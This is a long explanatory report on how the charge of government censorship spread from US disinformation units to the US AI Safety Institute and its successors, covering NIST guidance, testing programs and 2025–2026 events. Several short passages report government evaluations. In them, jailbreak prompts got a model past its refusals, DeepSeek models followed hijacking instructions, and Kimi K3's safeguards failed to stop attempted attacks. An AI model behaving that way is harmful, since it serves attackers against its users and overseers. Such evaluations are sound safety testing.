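| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Decision of the FBI director | 2017 | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on February 5, 2025 |
| State Department Global Engagement Center | Executive order, then an act of Congress with an expiry date | 2016 | Closed in December 2024 when Congress let its authority lapse |
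| Its successor, a smaller State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Internal decision | December 2024 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
| National Science Foundation misinformation grants | The foundation's general power to fund research, under a 1950 act | Various dates | The foundation began ending them in April 2025 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | None; a research center at a private university | 2019 | Lost most of its staff and its election work in 2024 |
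| Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit | Ministers' decision, with no act of its own | 2019 | Ministers renamed it in 2023 and kept it |

The FBI task force investigated covert campaigns by countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Bondi said that closing it would free resources and end the risk of "further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion", a complaint about prosecutors rather than content moderation. But conservatives had also accused the Justice Department of censorship, and the Fifth Circuit had found that the FBI probably coerced platforms.

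The same judges had cleared the State Department, but its Global Engagement Center, which handled much of the department's work on foreign propaganda, closed anyway. Republicans objected to its support for outside groups, especially the Global Disinformation Index, a British organization that had rated several conservative American news sites as risky for advertisers. Unlike the Disinformation Governance Board, the center was authorized by an act of Congress, but that authority expired after eight years unless lawmakers renewed it, and they declined to do so while Biden was still president. The department moved some of the staff to a new office, which Rubio closed four months later, accusing it of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans.

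The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, applied Trump's order most directly. It announced on April 18, 2025 that it would not support research on combating misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (MDM) if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. It also ended many grants, particularly those on diversity, for unrelated reasons.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university center outside government, had helped run the Election Integrity Partnership. It faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas, and by June 2024 its founding director and most of its staff had left or were about to leave. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, and pointed out that the original grants were running out. Outside pressure and expiring grants could both have contributed, since subpoenas make a center harder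 to fund.

A foreign focus was not enough to protect such units. The FBI and State Department units both dealt with foreign governments' propaganda, and critics still accused them of policing Americans. The cases in this section can't be used to estimate how often such units fail, because they are well known partly for having been attacked.

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit survived, although its critics had better evidence than the board's critics did. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the unit reported posts to platforms and recorded comments by opponents of the government's policy, including the epidemiologist Carl Heneghan and David Davis, a Conservative member of Parliament. After the press revealed this in 2023, Davis called for the unit to be closed. Michelle Donelan, a minister responsible for the unit, had reportedly tried several times to disband it.

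Instead the government renamed it the National Security and Online Information Team and said it dealt with foreign states, elections and deepfakes. A parliamentary committee criticized the team's secrecy in April 2024 and asked for an independent review. Labour won power that July and kept the team, which monitored online activity during riots that summer. Labour had not adopted the censorship charge as its own, and this is probably a more important difference from the American case than Britain's lack of a First Amendment, since no court ordered any of the American units to close.

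## How did the censorship charge reach the US AI Safety Institute?

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas did the most to extend the charge from social media to AI. He began in 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. House Republicans and a conservative media watchdog made similar accusations. In 2025, when Cruz was chairman, the committee's majority cited CISA as the cautionary example for new AI agencies. The critics' best evidence is a NIST guide that lists misinformation and hateful content among the risks of AI. But a different part of NIST produced that guide, and the tests the AI institute published in 2024 covered hacking, biology and software.

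### From "speech police" to the Senate report

Free-speech advocates were worried about AI rules before the institute had published any guidance. On February 6, 2024, when the institute was three months old, Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), told a House subcommittee that regulating AI could endanger free speech and the creation of knowledge (FIRE, *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on 'chilling threat' to free speech*, 2024).

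Cruz sharpened the accusation at a hearing on AI and privacy that July. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he said that federal regulators who talked about stopping "bias" or "misinformation" in AI were using "code for 'speech police.'" He supported some content rules, and in the same speech he promoted his Take It Down Act, which would make platforms remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, after a victim reported them. He objected to broad categories of harm that officials could stretch.

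Later that month the committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to give the institute the statutory basis it lacked. In another statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz told his colleagues that AI companies were exaggerating the dangers of their products, placing former employees in government and then applauding the resulting new bureaucracy. MeriTalk reported that he said the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political staff and people from large technology companies.

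The committee still approved the bill by voice vote. The bill's Republican sponsors included Todd Young, Roger Wicker and Marsha Blackburn, who in 2022 had complained to Mayorkas about a DHS alert on false election claims. Distrust of DHS's disinformation work did not automatically extend to the institute.

In a September 13 letter to RAND, a research organization that had helped the White House draft Biden's executive order on AI, Cruz described CISA's disinformation team and the order as parts of one campaign, run by "the very same" people and organizations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His evidence was that DHS had hired RAND in 2021 and 2022 to study misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, and that two RAND researchers had since suggested that the government set requirements for content moderation by AI platforms. This shows that the two efforts shared a contractor and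 that people outside government proposed such requirements, but not that NIST adopted the proposal.

In late 2024, Senator Cruz attacked the institute in a letter to the attorney general. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) quotes the letter at length. Cruz wanted the Justice Department to find out whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. He noted that the institute had cited the group several times in draft guidance and had admitted the group to its consortium of outside advisers. He warned that European rules on AI would bring European limits on speech, and pointed to the European Union's action against Elon Musk's X over alleged misinformation.

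Senator Cruz later made a similar complaint about another consortium member, the Future of Privacy Forum. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the consortium's real aim was a regulatory framework that officials could use for "policing speech". But the consortium had more than 280 members, including companies, universities and think tanks, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Membership alone is therefore weak evidence that an organization shaped the institute's policy.

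Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier* on December 18, 2024. In its subtitle, they accuse the federal government of trying to control AI "to Suppress Free Speech". Representative Harriet Hageman later relied on the report when she proposed a bill to let Americans seek redress for AI censorship. In *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, she said the staff had found that the Biden administration was already paying for AI censorship tools and coercing developers to suppress content.

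The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, followed up in 2025 with letters to 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he wanted records that would reveal "how and to what extent" the administration had coerced AI companies or colluded with them. He was still seeking this evidence although, by Hageman's account, Jordan's staff had already settled the point.

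The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, put the AI order and the institute seventh on a list of 57 Biden-era "censorship initiatives." MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* argued that the institute's safety practices were meant to restrict the information AI systems provide, and that writing them would require "subjective determinations on what speech to favor." The center named the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, and four of her colleagues as key individuals.

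The second half of that argument is reasonable if the first half is true, but the center cited no institute guideline or test to support the first half. The center also made basic mistakes in the entry. It described OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, as an open-source competitor to Google, and it said the order encouraged a 270-day pause in government research on open models, although NIST was publishing guidance at the 270-day mark.

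The Senate Commerce Committee majority's report came out the week before a hearing on jawboning in October 2025, according to the committee. Most of it is about CISA. In the few pages on AI, the majority described NIST's guidance and testing as the beginnings of a "censorship apparatus for AI", though much of the wording is conditional. For example, the majority wrote that it "may have been only a matter of time" before the Biden administration built a censorship regime for AI.

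The majority also looked for links to DHS and to university research. In May 2024, DHS's general counsel, Jonathan Meyer, had revived the group of lawyers that the department had earlier put on hold, and he expected it to spend much of its time on AI. The majority presented this as a plan to censor AI, but the passages it quoted are about DHS's own use of AI and threats from others misusing it.

Its other target was a National Science Foundation program that gives researchers access to computing power for AI. By the majority's count, the foundation had spent more than $66 million on misinformation research between 2021 and 2023. The example from the computing program itself is much weaker. It is a University of California, Berkeley project testing how well language models can measure things like income inequality and the representation of race in stories.

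### The argument at its strongest

Cruz and his allies never set out the whole argument in one place, but their points make a better case together than separately.

"Bias" and "misinformation" are categories of harm with no agreed legal definition, and most false speech is lawful, so officials who apply these terms have a great deal of discretion.

A developer may also follow guidance that is officially voluntary. Biden's order required companies building the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results. Cruz complained to RAND that these reports would reveal how well each model met NIST's "woke" standards. Because the Commerce Department has power over chip exports, a company might change a chatbot's answers on a disputed subject rather than risk being penalized for refusing.

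Early access to models makes the problem harder to detect. People can notice when their posts disappear from a social network. But if a developer changes a model before release because an official objected to its answers, users never learn what it would otherwise have told them, and the change affects everyone who asks. Cruz alluded to this when he accused the administration of wanting to decide what Americans could see "at the technology's outset".

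CISA's history is the reason to take the danger seriously even if an office begins with a narrow security task. Within two years of the agency's creation, its staff were forwarding Americans' posts about elections to social media platforms. An AI institute that tests models for biological weapons risks this year could be testing them for election misinformation a few years later, without any new vote in Congress.

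This is a good argument for limiting such an office in advance, but it concerns what officials could do. The critics also made claims about what NIST and its institute had already done, and those claims can be checked.

### Which office did what

The Senate majority wrote that NIST published its guide to generative AI under the institute's guidance, and that the institute "stood up" a testing program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's documents describe a different division of labor.

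| Document or activity | Responsible office | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1, a guide to generative AI (July 2024) | NIST's AI Innovation Lab, part of its Information Technology Laboratory | Twelve risks, including misinformation, bias and hateful content |
| ARIA (launched May 2024) | The same lab | How AI applications behave when people use them |
| AI 800-1, draft guidelines on misuse (July 2024 and January 2025) | AI Safety Institute | Preventing deliberate harm, such as weapons development and cyberattacks |
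| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) | AI Safety Institute | Access to new models for testing |
| Evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (November and December 2024) | AI Safety Institute | Biology, hacking, software and safeguards |

On July 26, 2024, NIST released several of these documents together. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, attributed only AI 800-1 to the institute.

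The confusion is understandable because all the documents came from one agency carrying out one executive order, and NIST publicized the institute's work alongside the rest. When it launched ARIA, NIST said that the results would support the institute's testing. The work was not completely separate inside the agency either, since AI 600-1 thanked Elham Tabassi, the institute's chief technology officer, among other NIST staff. The majority could fairly have said that the institute had colleagues who worked on misinformation, and that their findings might have reached its tests. Instead, it made the stronger claim that the institute ran the program.

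### AI 600-1 and "information integrity"

The critics' case is strongest against NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as AI 600-1, which lists "information integrity" as one of twelve risks. NIST was concerned that AI makes it easier to produce material that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction", or that someone could use in a large disinformation campaign.

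The guide does draw on the government's earlier work on false information. NIST took its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House roadmap for researchers, which the Senate majority cites as an example of the Biden administration's campaign against MDM. Another risk in the guide covers hateful language and "denigrating or stereotypical content", much of which is lawful in the United States. If a government agency advises companies to manage such speech, Cruz's question about who decides what counts is fair.

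NIST's guide, AI 600-1, names categories of risk but leaves companies to judge particular statements, so it comes close to being a content duty without quite being one. It does not rule on disputed opinions. Its discussion of information integrity mentions one specific falsehood, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The guide also discusses chatbots that confidently state invented facts, a fault that can lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis and that developers have their own reasons to fix. It suggests just over 200 actions, but it is voluntary and carries no penalties.

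The Senate majority made the guide look more concerned with speech than it was. It quoted four of the guide's twelve risks and omitted the others, including chemical and biological weapons, privacy and computer security. One of the four was obscene and abusive content, which NIST defines to include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images of adults made without their consent. Cruz's own bill was written to remove such images of adults.

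### ARIA

The majority then argued that AI 600-1 was "not merely guidance", because ARIA tested products for the risks it listed. The two were indeed connected, since NIST designed ARIA's first tests around risks in the guide. One kind of test was red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. The term comes from computer security, and the majority objected that the Biden administration had stretched it to cover social harms. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an overview of ARIA, supports this point by giving "false, toxic, or discriminatory outputs" as examples of the flaws that red-teamers look for.

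That definition would have allowed tests of political answers, but NIST's pilot covered far tamer subjects. According to NIST, five organizations submitted seven applications for one or more of three scenarios. In "TV Spoilers", an application had to discuss a television series knowledgeably without revealing what happens in upcoming episodes. "Meal Planner" tested whether it could adapt its suggestions to a person's diet and tastes. In "Pathfinder", it had to recommend travel using correct facts about places and landmarks, as ComplexDiscovery explained.

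The scenarios were substitutes for more serious problems. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* describes the spoilers as a stand-in for private data, intellectual property and dangerous information. An application that reveals plot twists it was meant to withhold may also reveal patient records. Only Pathfinder directly tested factual accuracy, and it dealt with geographical facts. The pilot did not cover vaccines or elections, though a later round could have applied the same method to them, which is the kind of drift Cruz feared.

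The majority also wrote that the administration "required" companies that had signed its voluntary AI pledge to undergo ARIA testing. The program's rules do not support this, since organizations chose whether to submit an application and which scenarios to enter. Once an application was in the pilot, it had to go through all three kinds of test (laboratory tests of the model, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users), a requirement that NIST (2024) added in a June 2024 revision of the evaluation plan. One of the sources the majority cited for its claim was NIST's announcement of the institute's separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

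In an interview with AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology, NIST described ARIA as a research program not designed for "operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes." NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* also calls it a research testbed.

NIST continued ARIA after the change of administration. It published a report on the pilot's design and methods in November 2025, shortly after the Senate majority's report, and lists a manual for planning similar evaluations from September 2026. The new administration had promised to end federal censorship but evidently did not think this required ending ARIA.

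### Synthetic content and AI 800-1

The institute's assignments included one subject closely related to speech, the authentication of AI-generated content. NIST also released a draft guide to synthetic content, AI 100-4, in April 2024, which AI 600-1 cites in a passage on deepfakes.

Authentication usually means finding out where a picture or recording came from, for example by checking for a hidden watermark or a record of edits. Nobody has to decide whether its message is true. A watermark would identify an AI-generated campaign video in the same way whether it came from a critic or a supporter. The risk is that officials might then press platforms to treat marked content as suspect, or might ask for marks only on some people's videos. Neither Cruz's 2024 statements nor the Senate majority's pages on AI describe a case of either.

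AI 800-1 was the institute's main guidance. It sets out seven approaches for developers to keep their models from helping people cause deliberate harm. NIST's examples of such harm were biological weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and did not include false statements about politics or medicine.

Still, the Senate majority found one phrase in the institute's own work that supports its case. In the glossary of the second draft, published in January 2025, the institute copied the definition of red-teaming from Biden's order, including the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". An official could use those words to justify testing a model's opinions, but their presence in a glossary is weak evidence that anyone had done so, particularly since the guidance was meant to prevent much narrower harms.

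### The agreements and the tests

The institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They fit the critics' argument better than ARIA does, because they involved leading developers, unreleased products and a government department with power over the industry. If an official had wanted to pressure a company about its chatbot's political answers, a meeting about an unreleased model would have been a convenient opportunity.

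The institute published two evaluations that year, both of which Brookings summarized, and they show some of what it did with this access. On November 19 it reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's testers measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared it with an earlier Claude and two OpenAI models. The new Claude had improved in every area.

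They also tested the model's safeguards. Using publicly available "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, they got it to give answers it should have refused. This was the nearest the institute came to judging content, because such a test needs a standard for what a model should refuse. Depending on the prompts chosen, that standard can be uncontroversial, such as refusing to help write malware, or it can extend to offensive opinions.

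The second evaluation, published on December 18, tested OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The model did better than the comparison models in some areas and worse in others.

Neither evaluation had a section on elections, public health claims, political bias or the accuracy of a model's answers about current events. The Senate majority gave no example of an institute official asking a developer to change what its model said on such a subject. Officials could have gone further in private conversations than in the published tests, and the records Jordan requested might show whether they did. On the public evidence, the institute measured what models could do and how well their restrictions worked.

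### What defenders and other free-speech advocates replied

The institute's supporters in Congress mostly answered that its work was voluntary. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2024, said it was developing "voluntary guidelines and tests". Young, her Republican co-sponsor, also spoke of voluntary standards. Cruz had already dismissed this reply in July by referring to "supposedly-optional" best practices. He had a point, since an arrangement that is voluntary in name can still be coercive, and the content of the tests is a better defense of the institute.

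Support from both parties also makes it harder to treat the institute as a partisan project. Basu reported on this support in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, tried to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill and promised in February 2025 to try again.

Unlike Cruz's argument, Lukianoff's does not depend on who ran ARIA or whether the institute had already censored anyone, because he was warning about what AI regulation might do to speech and knowledge. Someone can share his concern and still think the Senate majority misread the documents.

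Brookings made the fullest case for keeping the institute. It compared the institute's work to NIST's facial recognition tests. Developers have voluntarily submitted their software for these tests since 2017, and NIST ranks it by accuracy. Brookings wanted nonpartisan technical experts to test for "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety, a scope that would exclude most of what Cruz objected to.

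But Brookings also counted "persuasive disinformation" among the real risks that called for testing, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It praised a security company's report as a public service. The report found that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, was more likely than American models to produce biased content. To publish a finding like that, the AI Safety Institute would first have had to decide which answers were biased.

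## What became of the AI institutes after the charge?

The US AI Safety Institute still exists, under its third name. The Trump administration kept the institute's security tests, dropped its assignments on discrimination and AI-generated content, and gave it new work that includes judging political statements by Chinese chatbots. The institute lost much of its independence in 2026, but reporters linked this to fears of cyberattacks, hostility toward Anthropic and rivalry among officials, not to censorship. Britain renamed its institute in 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or free speech.

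### A new president and a new name

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed the order against "federal censorship" and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. NIST had created AISI to help carry out Biden's order, so the institute formally lost its main purpose, but it stayed open. Three days later Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February.

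Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are recent hires with weak job protection. AISI was little more than a year old, and its supporters feared it would lose most of its staff. In early March, NIST dismissed only about 70 people, and the institute kept working. The dismissals had little to do with speech, because the administration was dismissing recent hires across the government, and a new office had more of them than an old one.

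The first change that concerned content came in March, when Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement for members of the institute's consortium. NIST had removed mentions of AI safety, fairness and the labeling of synthetic content, and now asked members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". So the administration was replacing the previous administration's concerns about AI output with its own, not simply withdrawing from the subject.

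On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This is the best evidence that the censorship charge affected the institute, because the secretary in charge of it gave censorship as a reason for the change.

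Lutnick did not cite a test, a guideline or a request to a company to support his complaint. The complaint also fits AISI's record poorly, since AISI's guidance was voluntary and its published tests covered hacking, biology and software. In the same announcement, he told CAISI to keep testing models for national security risks. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the new name moved away from "safety" but that the body's main role seemed largely unchanged.

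### Which tasks ended, continued and began

| Task | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and voluntary standards | Yes, on safety, security and testing | Yes, mainly on security |
| Voluntary agreements to test developers' models | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Yes, named as the focus |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not on its list |
| Reducing algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Not on its list |
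| Comparing American and foreign AI | Not on its list | Yes |
| Checking adversaries' AI for "malign foreign influence" | Not on its list | Yes |
| Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | Not on its list | Yes |

Work on discrimination was the assignment closest to what Cruz had attacked, because deciding that a model's answer is biased can mean judging an opinion. The administration may have dropped it because of the censorship charge or as part of its wider campaign against diversity programs. Lutnick's announcement does not make clear which mattered more.

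The dropped work on content authentication had involved much less judgment of speech, and Republicans did not abandon the subject. In June 2026 the Republican-controlled House science committee approved a bill directing NIST to support research and standards on the origin of digital content, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Cruz warned in 2024 that the institute's foreign contacts would bring European limits on speech to the United States. CAISI now has instructions to argue against foreign rules, which directly addresses that complaint.

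### Deleting "misinformation" from the risk framework

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Its section on protecting free speech and American values in advanced AI contains three recommendations. NIST should revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. Agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them objective. CAISI should study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers. The text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies.

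The instruction on misinformation names a framework that does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, as CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out. NIST discusses false information in AI 600-1, the companion guide on generative AI that the Senate majority later attacked, but the instruction doesn't name that guide. NIST could reasonably read the plan as covering both documents. Still, the mistake suggests that the plan's drafters, like the Senate majority, broadly saw NIST as a censor and did not check what each document said.

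NIST has also been slow to act. The online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carries a notice that a revision is in progress. The delay probably matters little to companies, because the framework has always been voluntary.

The White House kept truth as a standard, writing in the plan that AI bought by the government should objectively reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas." The law firm Latham & Watkins summarized this part of the plan as an effort to keep federal AI tools free from "misinformation", the word that NIST was supposed to delete. The summary is loose but understandable, because an official who wants models to be truthful needs some way to recognize false answers, even if the official doesn't call them misinformation.

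The plan also gave CAISI more to do. Its staff were to hold meetings on testing at least twice a year, help federal agencies write their own AI evaluations, help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects and support research on controlling AI systems. The plan called the group of outside advisers, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the "NIST AI Consortium". Within two months of Lutnick's complaint about censorship, the White House was treating the institute as a useful part of its own program.

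### Testing Chinese models for party narratives

CAISI was already testing what Chinese models say about politics when it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on September 30, 2025. It listed censorship and weak security as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported how DeepSeek's models compared with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

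Most of the findings were about matters such as cost and security, not opinions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. DeepSeek's most secure model was, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. But CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions, and reported that DeepSeek's gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers echoing Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

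CAISI repeated this kind of test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST published a chart of each model's "CCP alignment score", with separate results for different languages. A model's agreement with a party does not measure its accuracy, since the party may be right about some things.

There is a good case for running these tests. Just Security, an online journal on security law, published an article arguing that Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points even when Americans run them on their own computers. Its examples are denying that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened and treating Beijing's territorial claims as settled. A business that builds a search tool on such a model would want to know this, and may find it expensive to test for on its own. The administration can also say that it is exposing a foreign government's censorship rather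 than censoring anyone itself. CAISI publishes its results and leaves people free to use the model.

The law probably supports the administration here. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government label three Canadian films "political propaganda" because the label did not stop anyone from showing or watching them. The answer would be different if officials obstructed access, as in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it.

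This task is lawful, but part of it is still a content duty. How much judgment it takes depends on the question. Testers can count how often a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen without deciding any political question. They need an answer key to mark a denial of the massacre as false, but the evidence for the massacre is overwhelming. Taiwan's status is harder to judge because it is disputed on legal, historical and political grounds. A tester who marks agreement with Beijing on Taiwan as misleading is doing much the same thing that critics accused the Disinformation Governance Board of planning to do. The main difference is that CAISI is judging a product's answers rather than citizens' posts.

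Judging models' political answers seems to be a small part of CAISI's work, and CAISI may sometimes leave it out. According to Just Security, CAISI found that each new Chinese model was more closely aligned with the party. But the five domains NIST listed for CAISI's May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro were hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI described the scope of its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, as capabilities, security and safeguards.

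### The order against "woke AI"

On the day the White House published the plan, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first means that models should answer factual questions truthfully and indicate when the evidence is uncertain. The second means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers. Trump cited DEI as the leading example of an ideology that distorts AI.

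The government's defense is that buying models is different from regulating them. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but that it has no obligation to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Any large customer can set requirements, and an agency that uses a chatbot to summarize historical records has a legitimate interest in accurate summaries. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

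But someone has to decide which answers are neutral, and "ideological bias" is no easier to define than "misinformation". Cruz complained in 2024 that officials can stretch vague words to cover opinions they dislike, and his complaint applies equally to this order. The order makes the problem worse by naming DEI as its main example. Some officials might judge a model biased for defending affirmative action but not for attacking it.

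Ordinary users may also be affected. Keeping a separate model for the government costs money, so a developer that wants federal contracts may change the model it offers to everyone. In a related case about groups that received federal money to fight AIDS, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could choose which programs to fund but could not make the groups adopt its views as their own. By that reasoning, a developer would have a weak case if an agency rejected a biased product, but a stronger one if officials demanded changes to its public chatbot.

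The order gives this job to purchasing officials and the White House budget office, not to CAISI. The institute could still become involved, because the AI Action Plan calls for NIST and CAISI to publish guidance on how agencies should evaluate the AI systems they use. If agencies asked for a standard test of neutrality, CAISI would be an obvious source.

### How the White House sidelined CAISI in 2026

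CAISI's most serious losses came a year after the renaming. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Earlier that year, the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

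CAISI had meanwhile extended its testing to more American developers, signing agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in addition to AISI's earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department removed the section describing the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its testing continued, but the removal made it harder for outsiders to see what the companies had agreed to, and so harder to answer fears of secret pressure.

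On June 2, Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the order as creating a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to powerful models, with no licensing requirement. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order put the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring how good the models are at hacking. Eight months earlier, the Senate Commerce Committee's majority had cited CISA as a warning about AI offices.

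A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story. At the time, officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Nobody quoted in the summary accused CAISI of censorship.

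The struggle for control among officials explains better than security why CAISI had to stop publishing altogether. The security explanation is plausible, because a detailed report on what a model can break into could help attackers, but CAISI could have withheld only the sensitive parts. Transformer described the same struggle over the Commerce Department's decision to place export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the center's findings seem to have had little influence on the outcome. The episode also showed that CAISI's parent department can restrict a developer's products, even though CAISI cannot.

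Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

### Support in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties defended the institute while the White House sidelined it. On June 25 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had tried to establish AISI by law under Biden. The bill would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032.

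The debate that day was about whether this was enough money. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because members did not yet know the right figures. House budget rules were also an obstacle to a larger sum, according to Transformer. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he favored more money too. Roll Call reported no dispute about speech, although the Senate majority had asked for guardrails against censorship at CAISI only eight months earlier.

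A law would make it harder for a president or a commerce secretary to abolish CAISI or rewrite its tasks, but it would not by itself make officials listen to the center. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, and some members have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy or State.

The day after the vote, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He praised CAISI's work on weaknesses in Chinese models and argued that publishing results helps American researchers and businesses. OpenAI also called for a stronger CAISI.

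Congress has provided CAISI with a modest sum, up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

### The autumn of 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and federal agencies began replacing the term "artificial intelligence". NASA's updated explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), cites the order at the top. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one followed a government-wide change in vocabulary, and it had no evident connection with censorship.

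The Associated Press reported on November 8, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some people thought closer contact with the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

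The critics in November feared that companies' allies in government would suppress what the institute said. This was almost the opposite of Cruz's warning that the institute would make companies suppress their models' output. Both problems become more likely when a small office works in private and depends on the goodwill of a few senior officials.

The AP also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. Exceptions included a joint evaluation by the American and British institutes of Kimi K3's hacking skills, which NIST published after Moonshot released the model on July 16. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of building working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting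 the attacks. The testers measured what the model could and would do, and did not have to judge its opinions.

CAISSI has also continued to publish guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take serious actions without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers monitoring agents, shutting them down, keeping evidence and notifying the government. On November 24, sixteen days after the AP's story, the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. Comments are open until February 22, 2027.

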